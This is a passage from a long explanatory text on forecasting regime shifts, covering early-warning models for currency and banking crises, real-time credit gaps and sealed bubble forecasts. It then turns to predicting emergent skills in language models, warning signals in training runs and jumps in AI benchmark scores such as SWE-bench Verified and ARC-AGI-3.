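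The system also ranked the countries by risk, and the correlation between this ranking and the severity of the crises was 0.54. But it placed Thailand, which had the worst crisis, 16th out of 23, and Indonesia, which had the third worst, 18th. It ranked the Philippines first, though the Philippine crisis was the eighth worst.

Two rival models did no better than guessing. One, by Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose, used annual data from about 100 countries. The other, by Jeffrey Sachs, Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco, used six predictors to explain which of 20 countries suffered most after Mexico's crisis of December 1994. Its R² was 0.69, but six random predictors would reach 6/19, or 0.32, on average with that many countries. When Berg and Pattillo added three countries, the R² fell to 0.44, and the model's forecasts accounted for only 1% of the variation in the ranking for 1997.

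Tornell later published a modified version that did seem to predict 1997 from the 1994–95 data. He estimated its coefficients on data from before the test period but chose its form after that period. Berg and Pattillo cite a study by Matthieu Bussière and Christian Mulder, who tested this version on the 1998 crises and found it performed poorly.

Staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) began tracking several currency-crisis models in 1999. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reports that one of two long-horizon models did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The results for the other were inconclusive, and two short-horizon models from the private sector generally did poorly. A model with a modest record can still be worth consulting, because the alternatives may be worse. Moody's, for example, did not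 downgrade most of the Asian countries until their crises had begun.

### Machine learning and banking crises

*An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2018) tested whether machine learning could improve predictions of these crises. The data covered 22 banking crises in 15 rich countries between 1970 and 2016. The models predicted whether a crisis would begin five to twelve quarters later, using ten variables such as credit, house prices, investment and the current account (roughly, the balance of trade and income with other countries).

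They scored the models by "relative usefulness". When misses and false alarms matter equally, this simplifies to

usefulness = hit rate − false-alarm rate

so a model that always or never gives a warning scores 0. The simplest of the five methods was a logit, or logistic regression. The others can fit much more complicated patterns. A k-nearest-neighbours model, for instance, looks up the past quarters that most resemble the present one. Beutel and colleagues tuned these methods by cross-validation on data from before mid-2005, then made a new forecast for every quarter to the end of 2016.

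| Method, with all ten variables | Fitted to all the data | Forecasts for 2005–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Decision tree | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Support vector machine | 0.93 | −0.19 |

The random forest separated past crises from calm periods almost perfectly but had no skill on new data. Beutel and colleagues explain why such a close fit should have been a warning. Suppose the true chance of a crisis is 80% in half of all quarters and 20% in the other half. Someone who knew these chances and warned of a crisis in every high-risk quarter would have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, for a score of 0.60. A model that scores 0.99 on past data has almost certainly fitted random variation as well as real differences in risk.

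There are also reasons to discount the logit's success somewhat. It scored higher on new data than on the data used to fit it, which suggests that the test period was unusually easy. Thirteen of the 22 crises came before the global financial crisis of 2007–08. That crisis dominates the test, so the remaining nine are far from independent. Beutel and colleagues chose the variables on economic grounds before running the models, but by then it was well known that credit and house prices had mattered in 2008. With only the macroeconomic variables, such as growth and inflation, every method including the logit scored below zero.

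Other studies have found that machine learning performs better. Lucia Alessi and Carsten Detken reported an AUC of 0.94 for a random forest and 0.84 and 0.93 for two logits, so the forest beat the better logit by only 0.01. Katsuyuki Tanaka and colleagues found a larger advantage in predicting the failure of individual banks. Both results come from cross-validation, which can overstate the accuracy of flexible models.

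Markus Holopainen and Peter Sarlin's result is harder to dismiss, because they ran a proper hindcast and most of their machine-learning methods beat the logit. Beutel and colleagues think the two studies' results differ because of the training data. More than 95% of the pre-crisis quarters in Holopainen and Sarlin's study fell in the test period, so the first forecasts depended on a handful of observations, whereas nearly 60% were available from the start in Beutel and colleagues' study. Their explanation is a conjecture, but it fits their finding that the logit did worse when they removed the first ten years of data.

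Flexible methods may also need more crises than either study had. Kristina Bluwstein and colleagues at the Bank of England reported in 2020 that machine learning generally beat logistic regression on data for 17 countries going back to 1870. The shorter record shows only that the extra flexibility did more harm than good when there were about a dozen crises to learn from.

### The credit gap in real time

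One of the ten variables was the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far private debt, as a share of national income, is above its long-run trend. The Basel III banking rules use it as a guide to when banks should build up extra capital. But the estimated trend at any date changes once later data arrive.

Suppose a country's debt, measured every five years, is 100, 100, 100, 120 and 140% of GDP. A straight trend line fitted to these five points by least squares reaches 132% at the last date, so the gap between debt and trend is 8 percentage points. Ten years later, an analyst fits a new line to all seven points and recalculates the gap for that same date.

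| Debt in the next two readings | Gap at the time | Same gap, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 120, then 100 | 8 | 26 |
| Rises to 160, then 180 | 8 | −3 |

The recalculated gap is three times as large if the boom ends, but disappears if debt keeps growing. It therefore depends on whether a bust followed, which is what the indicator is supposed to predict.

The official method uses a flexible curve instead of a straight line, but it has the same problem. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl found in 2011 that revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap itself and came mainly from changes in the trend, and less from revised statistics. Beutel and colleagues avoided most of this problem by calculating each quarter's trend only from data up to that quarter. The first ten years in each country still relied on later data, which the method needs to start. Those years were used only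 for training, so they could not directly inflate the test scores.

The real-time gap can still be useful despite its large revisions. A forecaster needs a number that tends to be high before crises, and the real-time gap can meet that need even if it is a poor estimate of the final gap.

### Sealed forecasts of bubbles

Didier Sornette's group at ETH Zurich tried a stricter procedure in its Financial Bubble Experiment, which began in November 2009. The group wrote forecasts of when certain bubbles would end, but at first published only a digital fingerprint of each document. It released the documents about six months later. Anyone could then check them against the fingerprints, which would not have matched if the group had changed a single character. Keeping the forecasts secret also prevented them from influencing the market.

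The forecasts came from fitting this equation to prices:

ln(price) = A + (t_c − t)^m × [B + C cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)]

Here t is time, t_c is the most likely end of the bubble, and the other letters are constants. The equation describes a price that grows faster and faster, with swings that become more rapid as t_c approaches. The theory is that investors imitate one another until the market becomes unstable. The equation has seven constants to fit, and quite different values of t_c can match the same prices almost equally well.

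The group cannot alter a sealed forecast, but sealing does not settle how to score it. In the group's theory, a bubble can end in a crash or merely in slower growth, so many price paths could count as a success. For example, the price of gold, one of the first four assets, fell by more than a tenth between early December 2009 and early February 2010, which looks like the end of a bubble. But it set a new record by mid-May and rose far higher in 2011. A forecast that gold would peak around December would have been right over a two-month horizon but badly wrong over two years.

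Prices fall by a tenth fairly often without any bubble. A fair test would need a fixed definition of when a bubble ends, a comparison with randomly chosen windows of the same length, and sealed forecasts for assets the group did not consider bubbles. Even four correct forecasts out of four would put the lower bound on the hit rate at only 0.47.

### Can a warning prevent the event?

People can heed a warning and prevent a crisis, so defenders of an indicator sometimes argue that a false alarm was a success. Berg and Pattillo point out that a good warning system might stop working once it is published, because governments or their creditors would act on it. The IMF's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2010) describes a warning exercise intended to prompt such action, since it also sets out the policy changes that each risk would require.

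To argue that a particular false alarm helped prevent a crisis, a defender of the indicator would have to show that officials knew of the warning, changed policy because of it, and did so early enough to matter. Comparing many countries would give better evidence. If prevention is common, countries that acted should have had fewer crises than countries that had equally strong warnings but did not act. However, the countries that acted may also be better governed in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

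The yield curve's false alarm cannot be defended on the grounds that its warning led policymakers to prevent a recession. The Federal Reserve kept raising interest rates until July 2023, well after the curve had inverted, and did not cut them until September 2024. Large budget deficits may have helped to keep the economy growing, but they were not a response to the yield curve. The same defence is also weak for the Sahm rule. Although the Federal Reserve cut rates only weeks after the rule's signal, the rule is meant to detect a recession that has already begun, and lower interest rates usually take many months to affect the economy.

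Governments could not have caused the false alarms in Berg and Pattillo's test by heeding the warnings and preventing crises either, because Berg and Pattillo calculated the warnings for 1995 and 1996 after the Asian crisis. Some governments may still have noticed the same dangers in their own statistics and acted.

That test also suggests a limit on how many of the system's errors prevention could explain. No one acted on the warnings in the test, and 37% of them were followed by a crisis. If the system had then gone into use with the same accuracy, and governments had prevented every crisis it warned of, all of its warnings would look false, but 63 of every 100 would have been false anyway. Prevention also cannot explain misses, because they gave governments no warning to act on, and the system missed three-quarters of the pre-crisis months.

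A warning can also cause the crisis it predicts. Berg and Pattillo note that investors who all watch the same variable may start a crisis by selling when it worsens. Anyone who excludes false alarms from an indicator's record on the grounds that the warnings prevented crises should therefore also check whether some of its hits were self-fulfilling.

A forecaster can deal with the problem by adding a clause to the frozen rule. For a recession indicator, the clause might exclude any case in which the central bank cuts its rate by at least one percentage point within six months of a warning. The exclusion would apply whether or not a recession followed, because dropping only the failures would inflate the score. Without such a clause, a forecaster can use the defence for any indicator, including one that gives warnings at random.

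## Can the appearance of a new skill in an AI model be forecast?

A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower its loss. The loss on a token, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. As developers build larger models and use more computing power, the average loss falls along a smooth curve that they can extrapolate well. Individual skills are harder to forecast because some appear abruptly.

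A forecaster may want to know how large a model must be to have a skill, which means comparing many finished models, or when a skill will appear during the training of one model. The second problem is closer to forecasting a regime shift, because a single system changes over time and the forecaster can watch it for warnings.

### Jumps with size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, refers to a list of 137 emergent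 abilities.

It was also hard to predict from a model's failure whether larger models would fail. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's design was to blame. A later Google model, PaLM, did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters, without the design changes they had suggested.

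Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring creates most of these jumps. Suppose a task has L steps, and the model gets credit only if every step is right. If it gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, then

chance of success = p^L

| Accuracy per step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 20 steps |
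|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.85 | 44% | 4% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% |

Accuracy per step rises gradually from 0.80 to 0.95, but success on the 20-step task rises from about 1% to 36%. A short test can make the jump look even sharper. A model with a 1.2% chance of success per question has about a 30% chance of getting nothing right on a 100-question test, so it can appear to lack the skill entirely.

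Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many tokens of each answer were wrong, the scores improved smoothly with model size. When they added more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice questions disappeared when they used the Brier score, which is calculated from the probabilities a model gives to the answers.

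Wei and colleagues had already raised the same possibility. They found that the loss on six of the tasks improved even among models whose scores were still flat, but they thought scoring was at best part of the explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) supports their view. It reports that on two large multiple-choice tests, performance improved sharply once the loss fell below a certain level, even under the Brier score, so using a smoother score removes only some of the jumps.

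A smooth score also has to track the outcome people care about. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) criticises the count of wrong tokens on a word-unscrambling task because the count correlated poorly with whether the whole answer was right and barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones.

Even when the formula holds, small errors in p cause large errors in the forecast. On the 20-step task, an accuracy of 0.93 per step gives a 23% chance of success, and 0.97 gives 54%. Multiple-choice scores are harder still to forecast because they depend on the wrong options as well as the right one, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.30 to 0.40, but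 also raises that of one wrong answer from 0.25 to 0.45. The larger model gets the question wrong.

### Jumps by luck

Most studies of emergence train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some models adding well and others failing. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two clusters remained when they used a continuous score based on loss.

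One series of models can therefore show a jump that another would not. Suppose 30% of training runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. If a developer trains one model of each size, there is a 42% chance that only the larger model succeeds, an 18% chance that both do, and a 12% chance that only the smaller one does. So a forecast for one model should be a probability, even if the forecaster knows the trend exactly.

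It's less clear how much luck matters in large models, because training them many times costs too much. Zhao and colleagues approximated repeated training by resetting part of a 500-million-parameter model and training it further, 80 times, on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, some runs learned to answer in the required format and others scored near zero. When they made up more than 20%, every run scored at least about as well as guessing. With a model three times as large, every run reached that level even at 10%. Luck may therefore matter most near the size at which a skill first becomes learnable.

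### Forecasts from smaller models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast a skill using only models that did not have it. They relied on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Fine-tuning made the skill appear in weaker models, and the more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. They described this pattern with two equations:

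score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

E = k(log D)^α + C

E is the loss at which the skill starts to appear, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are constants. The researchers fitted the equations to fine-tuned copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at many points in its training. They then reduced D to the few examples a user might put in a prompt, which gave the value of E for a model without fine-tuning. They tested the result on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

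The method forecast E to within 0.1 nats of its true value on all four tasks. On a broad knowledge test and a set of school mathematics problems, it could forecast the skill from models trained with about a quarter of the computing power at which the skill appeared. On tests of common sense and grammar, it needed models trained with about half.

These were real out-of-sample forecasts, but Snell and colleagues already knew that the skill would appear in all four tasks, so we can't tell from them how often the method forecasts a skill that never appears. The method's first equation also assumes a threshold, much like the equation Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used to estimate when the Atlantic circulation would collapse. Snell and colleagues compared several versions of the method on the same four tasks, so the reported errors may be slightly too low.

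Meta's Llama 2 models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. Snell and colleagues also forecast that if Meta trained a larger model on the same data, the skill would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this forecast. The predicted threshold was only 0.15 nats beyond the largest Llama 2, so an error of 0.1 nats would be large by comparison.

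Forecasting is easier once smaller models have some of the skill. Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's performance, which used models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computing power. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39%. On the others, the scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction or jumped.

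The 39% measures fit in one set of models, so it is not the share of tasks that anyone could forecast. Details of the test can also change the result. When Lourie and colleagues compared two studies of the same tasks, scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one but followed a clean trend in the other. A reading test showed no trend in one study, mainly because the models in that study were too similar in loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss corresponds to ability if developers keep the training data the same. A forecast based on loss should therefore be more reliable for a larger version of an existing model than for a model trained on new data.

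Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to learn the patterns from 144 training runs of other models, instead of choosing an equation themselves. The network then used the first 20% of a new run to forecast scores on 66 tasks over the rest of the run. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve fitted to the loss, even though Hu and colleagues gave that curve the actual future loss. The curve's errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on new runs of familiar ones.

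Much of the network's advantage comes from using each task's past scores. A version that used only those scores had an average error of about 2.1 points on the ten main tests, compared with 1.8 for the full network, 3.6 for the curve and 5.5 for always forecasting the task's average. The comparison leaves out a forecast that repeats the last score, which can be hard to beat over short horizons. An average error also gives little information about jumps. If one task in 15 jumped by 30 points, a forecaster who missed the jump but predicted the other tasks perfectly would have an average error of 2 points.

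### When a skill appears during training

Skills seem to appear in a fairly regular order within a single training run. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports similar orders in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, even when they were trained on different data. Developers could use this order to check whether a run is ahead of or behind schedule, but they could not predict from the order alone when a skill will appear.

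The point in training at which a skill appears varies with the random seed. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a public family of language models. They tested skills such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. Models of the same size learned to do this at different times, and some of the smallest never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

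Each skill appeared together with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. To test whether this change caused the skill, Baherwani and colleagues inserted the attention patterns from just after the skill appeared into the version of the model saved just before. This produced most of the skill. The result is good evidence that the change caused the skill, but the change gave no advance warning, because both appeared between the same two saved versions.

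Other researchers look for warnings of grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly generalises to new ones. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, trained small models on two artificial language tasks. At intervals, Xu updated one copy of the model on two batches of data in turn, updated another copy on the same batches in the opposite order, and measured how far apart the two copies ended up. On one task, 12 of 13 runs generalised, and this distance rose sharply beforehand in 11 of those 12. On the other task, it rose sharply beforehand in all 15 runs that generalised.

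Xu also found that the lead time grew with the time to generalisation. On the first task, it was proportional to that time raised to the power of 1.18, with an R² of 0.990. This fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lead time is the generalisation time minus the time of the signal, so generalisation time is on both sides of the comparison. Varying the size of the training updates made generalisation take anywhere from 1,700 to 115,000 steps. Over that range, the lead time of a useless signal that always appeared at step 1,000 would have grown from 700 to 114,000 steps, which corresponds to a power of about 1.2.

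The negative cases are a bigger problem. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), an earlier study of the same signal on arithmetic tasks, reports that its measurements could not be used to predict which tasks a model would learn to generalise. The size of the signal distinguished these tasks from the others only in retrospect.

### Howe's forecasts of copying

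The most thorough test of this kind is a single-author preprint on small models, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, July 2026). Howe tried to forecast when a model would learn to copy text from earlier in the same sequence. For example, if a document mentions "Marta Okafor" once, a model with this skill will predict "Okafor" after the next "Marta".

The skill requires two attention heads that work in sequence. The first, a previous-token head, adds to each token information about the one before it, so "Okafor" is marked as following "Marta". When "Marta" appears again, the second, an induction head, finds the token with that mark and raises the probability of repeating it. Because the second head depends on the first, Howe expected the first to form earlier and serve as a warning.

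He trained 30 models with the same design on the same artificial language, using different random seeds. He counted the skill as present once a model's loss on repeated text was at least 2 nats lower, meaning it gave the correct token about seven times the probability. The skill appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when a score for the previous-token head reached 0.10.

The alarms came in almost the same order as the models acquired the skill, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median lead time was 975 steps, or about 15% of the time the models took to acquire the skill. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) had shown that settings such as the amount of text in each update affect when induction heads form, but those settings were the same for all 30 models, so they could not explain the differences between them.

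The training loss ranked the models equally well, at 0.977, but it gave a median of only 50 steps of warning, even with a threshold Howe chose in hindsight. The loss fell quickly because the models were already acquiring the skill, so this rule detected the change but barely forecast it. Howe had planned to compare the two indicators by their correlation alone, and he reports the tie as a failed prediction. He has since required both a ranking score and a lead time for every indicator.

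Howe forecast that each model would gain the skill between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. He set the interval's width on 15 models, and it then contained the true date for all of the other 15. A fixed interval that ignored the alarm would have to be 1,750 steps wide to cover all 30 models, almost six times the width of his, so the alarm gave information about individual models.

Howe then froze the rule and applied it to new models. In the first blind test, the models were wider and the language repeated itself less often, and the intervals covered 10 of 10 runs. In the second, he replaced the language with a new one, and the intervals covered 9 of 10. If the runs are independent, 19 successes out of 20 give a 95% lower bound of 0.78 on the share of runs that the intervals cover. Howe recorded the rules publicly before he had the data, but he chose the tests and scored them himself.

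### Runs in which the skill cannot form

Howe also created negative cases, which most earlier studies lacked. Ten runs used the same language with all repetition removed, so the model had nothing to learn copying from. In five others, the model had only one layer and could not build the two-step mechanism. The alarm never went off in these 15 runs or in six more negative cases from the two blind tests.

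These negative cases turned out to be an easy test. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition, which would have caused false alarms, but it never did. The language was so simple that a model could predict the next token without using earlier ones, so the head was useful only when there was something to copy.

He therefore designed a language to make his own rule give false alarms. In this language, the token before the current one also affected what came next, so a previous-token head was useful for a reason unrelated to copying. His first two designs failed because one was too hard for the models to learn and the other gave them so much else to learn that copying didn't develop before training ended. With the third, the simple rule gave a false alarm in all 10 runs where copying could not form.

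Howe had also committed to a combined rule before this test, which required the previous-token head and some early improvement in copying to be present at the same time. This rule gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where the skill could form, it ranked the arrival times perfectly, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps. Early improvement in copying was also unreliable alone, giving brief false alarms in two of ten runs.

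With no false alarms in ten runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. Across all 33 of Howe's negative cases, the upper limit for the combined rule is about 9%. This limit applies only to the few ways he blocked the skill, and other languages could cause false alarms in ways he did not anticipate.

### When the training settings change

The fixed lead time did not hold when Howe changed certain training settings. When he halved the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, the gap between the alarm and the skill became 2.27 times as long. Halving the amount of text used for each update had a similar effect. With a gap of roughly 2,200 steps, his original interval would have ended more than 1,000 steps too early. The first two blind tests had succeeded partly because their changes barely affected the pace of learning.

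Looking back over 80 runs, he found that the alarm typically came at 84% of the training steps needed for the skill to appear, with a range of 74% to 90%. He used this to make a new rule, which predicts that the skill will appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step at which the alarm came. He fixed the rule before a third blind test, at a new learning rate, and the skill appeared within the predicted range in all five runs. Five successes out of five give a lower bound of only 0.55 on the rule's success rate.

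The new rule applies more widely but is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the predicted interval for the skill's appearance runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,500. This is nearly as wide as the fixed interval that would cover all 30 original models without an alarm. In the third test, the skill appeared at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step, so a narrower interval may be possible, but Howe would have to test it on new runs. He has no firm explanation for the 84%.

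Howe also reports several failures from earlier work on grokking, where he had data from 466 training runs. One indicator that appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning failed a confirmation test, giving false alarms on new negative cases. It had mostly been detecting changes he had made to the training. In another set of runs, models that could not generalise showed more apparent progress than successful models had shown before generalising. No indicator there could give useful warnings with a false-alarm rate below 5%.

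A third failure occurred when the training method changed. An indicator that combined several measurements gave few false alarms and a median warning of 10,400 steps under ordinary training. It stopped working when Howe altered the training, because his changes disrupted the measurements that had prevented false alarms. A simpler indicator kept working but was more prone to false alarms in other data. So a low false-alarm rate under one training method does not guarantee that an indicator will work under another.

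### From small models to large ones

Howe examined seven public models from three families, all trained by other groups, and found that the previous-token head also formed first in each. This is evidence that the order is general, but it does not test the timing. In the five Pythia models, the induction head and the skill both appeared between the same two saved versions. His specific predictions for Pythia were wrong, because the previous-token head formed earlier than he expected and the training loss gave a better warning.

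He argues that public models cannot test forecasts for individual runs, because each configuration has only one run. The ten Pythia runs per size that Baherwani and colleagues used are an exception. They may not help test forecasts of copying, because the Pythia models learn it between steps 512 and 1,000, and no versions saved between those steps are available. But versions are available every 1,000 steps after that, so researchers could use them to test warnings of skills that appear later.

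The developer of a very large model also usually trains it only once, whereas Howe's fixed rule relied on 15 similar runs to measure the time between the alarm and the skill's appearance. A developer could measure this gap on smaller models and assume that it stays the same fraction of training time, but Howe has tested that assumption only on tiny two-layer models.

Most skills that worry developers also have no known precursor. Howe knew which head to watch because researchers had already worked out how models copy text. Nobody has a similar account of how a model learns to plan an attack on a computer network, for example. Such a skill may depend on many mechanisms, and some of them may form for other reasons, as the previous-token head did in the trap language.

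Large models lack negative cases too, so Howe suggests building a library of runs in which a skill cannot form because developers have removed the relevant training data or restricted the model's design. This would be very expensive at full size, and removing everything that could teach a broad skill may be impossible. Developers could start with a narrow skill in medium-sized models and freeze the warning rule before training. This would test whether Howe's results hold beyond tiny models, but not whether they extend to skills with unknown precursors.

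## Can jumps in AI benchmark scores, or a change in the pace of progress, be forecast?

Researchers usually measure AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark score draws on many skills, so it might be easier to forecast than the appearance of a single skill. Forecasters also learn whether they were right within months, because companies release new models often.

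Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods of forecasting the best score that any model would reach on a benchmark. Two of them predict the score directly from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. The other four first use a straight line to predict a general measure of ability from the date or the computing power, then use an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score. The general measure was either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers, or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models.

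They had 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, then ran an expanding-window test, which gave three rounds of forecasts. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

| General measure | Forecast from computing power | Forecast from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
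| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

All four straight lines had an R² above 0.91, including those used by the best and worst methods. The R² values are high partly because the researchers fitted the lines only to frontier models, those that no earlier model (or none with less computing power) had outperformed. Scores in such a series can only rise, and a straight line fits almost any rising series well. For example, if eight evenly spaced readings rise by random amounts drawn from an exponential distribution, the average R² is about 0.9.

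The test errors are more informative, but they also have weaknesses. Few models were at the frontier, so luck could have affected the ranking of the methods. Some test periods lasted only two months, which gives little evidence about forecasts a year ahead. The comparison included only the six methods, not a forecast that repeats the best score so far.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then used the method based on release date and Elo to forecast scores for January 2026. The method had come second in the backtest, but Elo ratings were available for almost every leading model. They made separate forecasts for models in a simple harness (the software that gives a model tools, instructions and memory) and for the best public results.

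| Benchmark | Tasks | Simple harness | Best public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity challenges | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering (human experts score 1) | 0.73 | – |

The simple-harness forecasts for the first two benchmarks apply to one setup, with a limit of 50 messages per task. To score them fairly, someone would have to run the models of January 2026 in that same setup, because the harness can greatly change the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in Pimpale and colleagues' own harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

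The clearest test is the 87% forecast for the best result on SWE-bench Verified. The best reported scores in January 2026 were just over 80%, including the 80.9% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast was about 6 points too high. A forecast of no change from the earlier 62.2% would have been about 19 points too low. The method did much better than that, but this is only one result.

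Faults in the benchmark make even this result hard to interpret. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, out of the benchmark's 500. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. If no correct solution could pass those tests, correct solutions alone could score at most about 84%, which is below the forecast. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The forecast assumed that scores could rise to 100%, so part of its error may come from the benchmark rather than from a wrong estimate of progress.

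Some of the other forecasts are almost impossible to get wrong. The 95% interval for when models would match human experts on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval that wide may accurately reflect the uncertainty, but we would learn little about the method if the outcome fell inside it.

### Experts' forecasts

Human forecasters have also underestimated progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which is stronger evidence against the superforecasters' estimate than against the specialists'.

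Other forecasters expected slow progress and were right. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* shows a 16% chance that the top entry in the 2025 ARC Prize competition would score at least 50%. The winner scored 24.03% (ARC Prize, 2025). Entrants had to use far less computing power than the large AI companies, so this result does not measure what the best models could do.

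### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, provides a clearer case of a jump. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of simple games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with human testers, so solving a level by trial and error earns little credit.

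ARC Prize (2026) reported a best AI score of 0.26% when it launched the benchmark on 25 March. After a slight change to the scoring in April, the best launch score was 0.50%. Later results come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All the scores in the table are from ARC Prize's standard harness.

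| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.5% |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| By late July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

In March there was no trend to extrapolate, because the benchmark was new. By June a forecaster had two record scores, 0.5% and 1.5%. An S-shaped curve becomes a straight line on the scale of log odds:

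log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale the two scores are −5.29 and −4.18. Extending the line through them gives 6.6% for early September and doesn't reach 50% until February 2027. A line through the June and July records would have given 85% for early September. The same method's forecast would thus have risen by 78 percentage points in less than two months, and the actual score was between the two forecasts.

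### How much of the jump came from the models

The harness has a large effect on these scores. OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and, once the record grew too long, deleted its oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. With similar settings, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the games ARC Prize uses for official scores.

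TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared this 99.9% with the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

Smaller differences in scores need caution. ARC Prize had little time, so it tested Claude Opus 5 only at the "high" reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% at its own "high" setting, so comparing the two models' best scores somewhat exaggerates the gap between them. GPT-6 Astra also scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off but only 17.5% at the "low" setting, so more reasoning did not always help.

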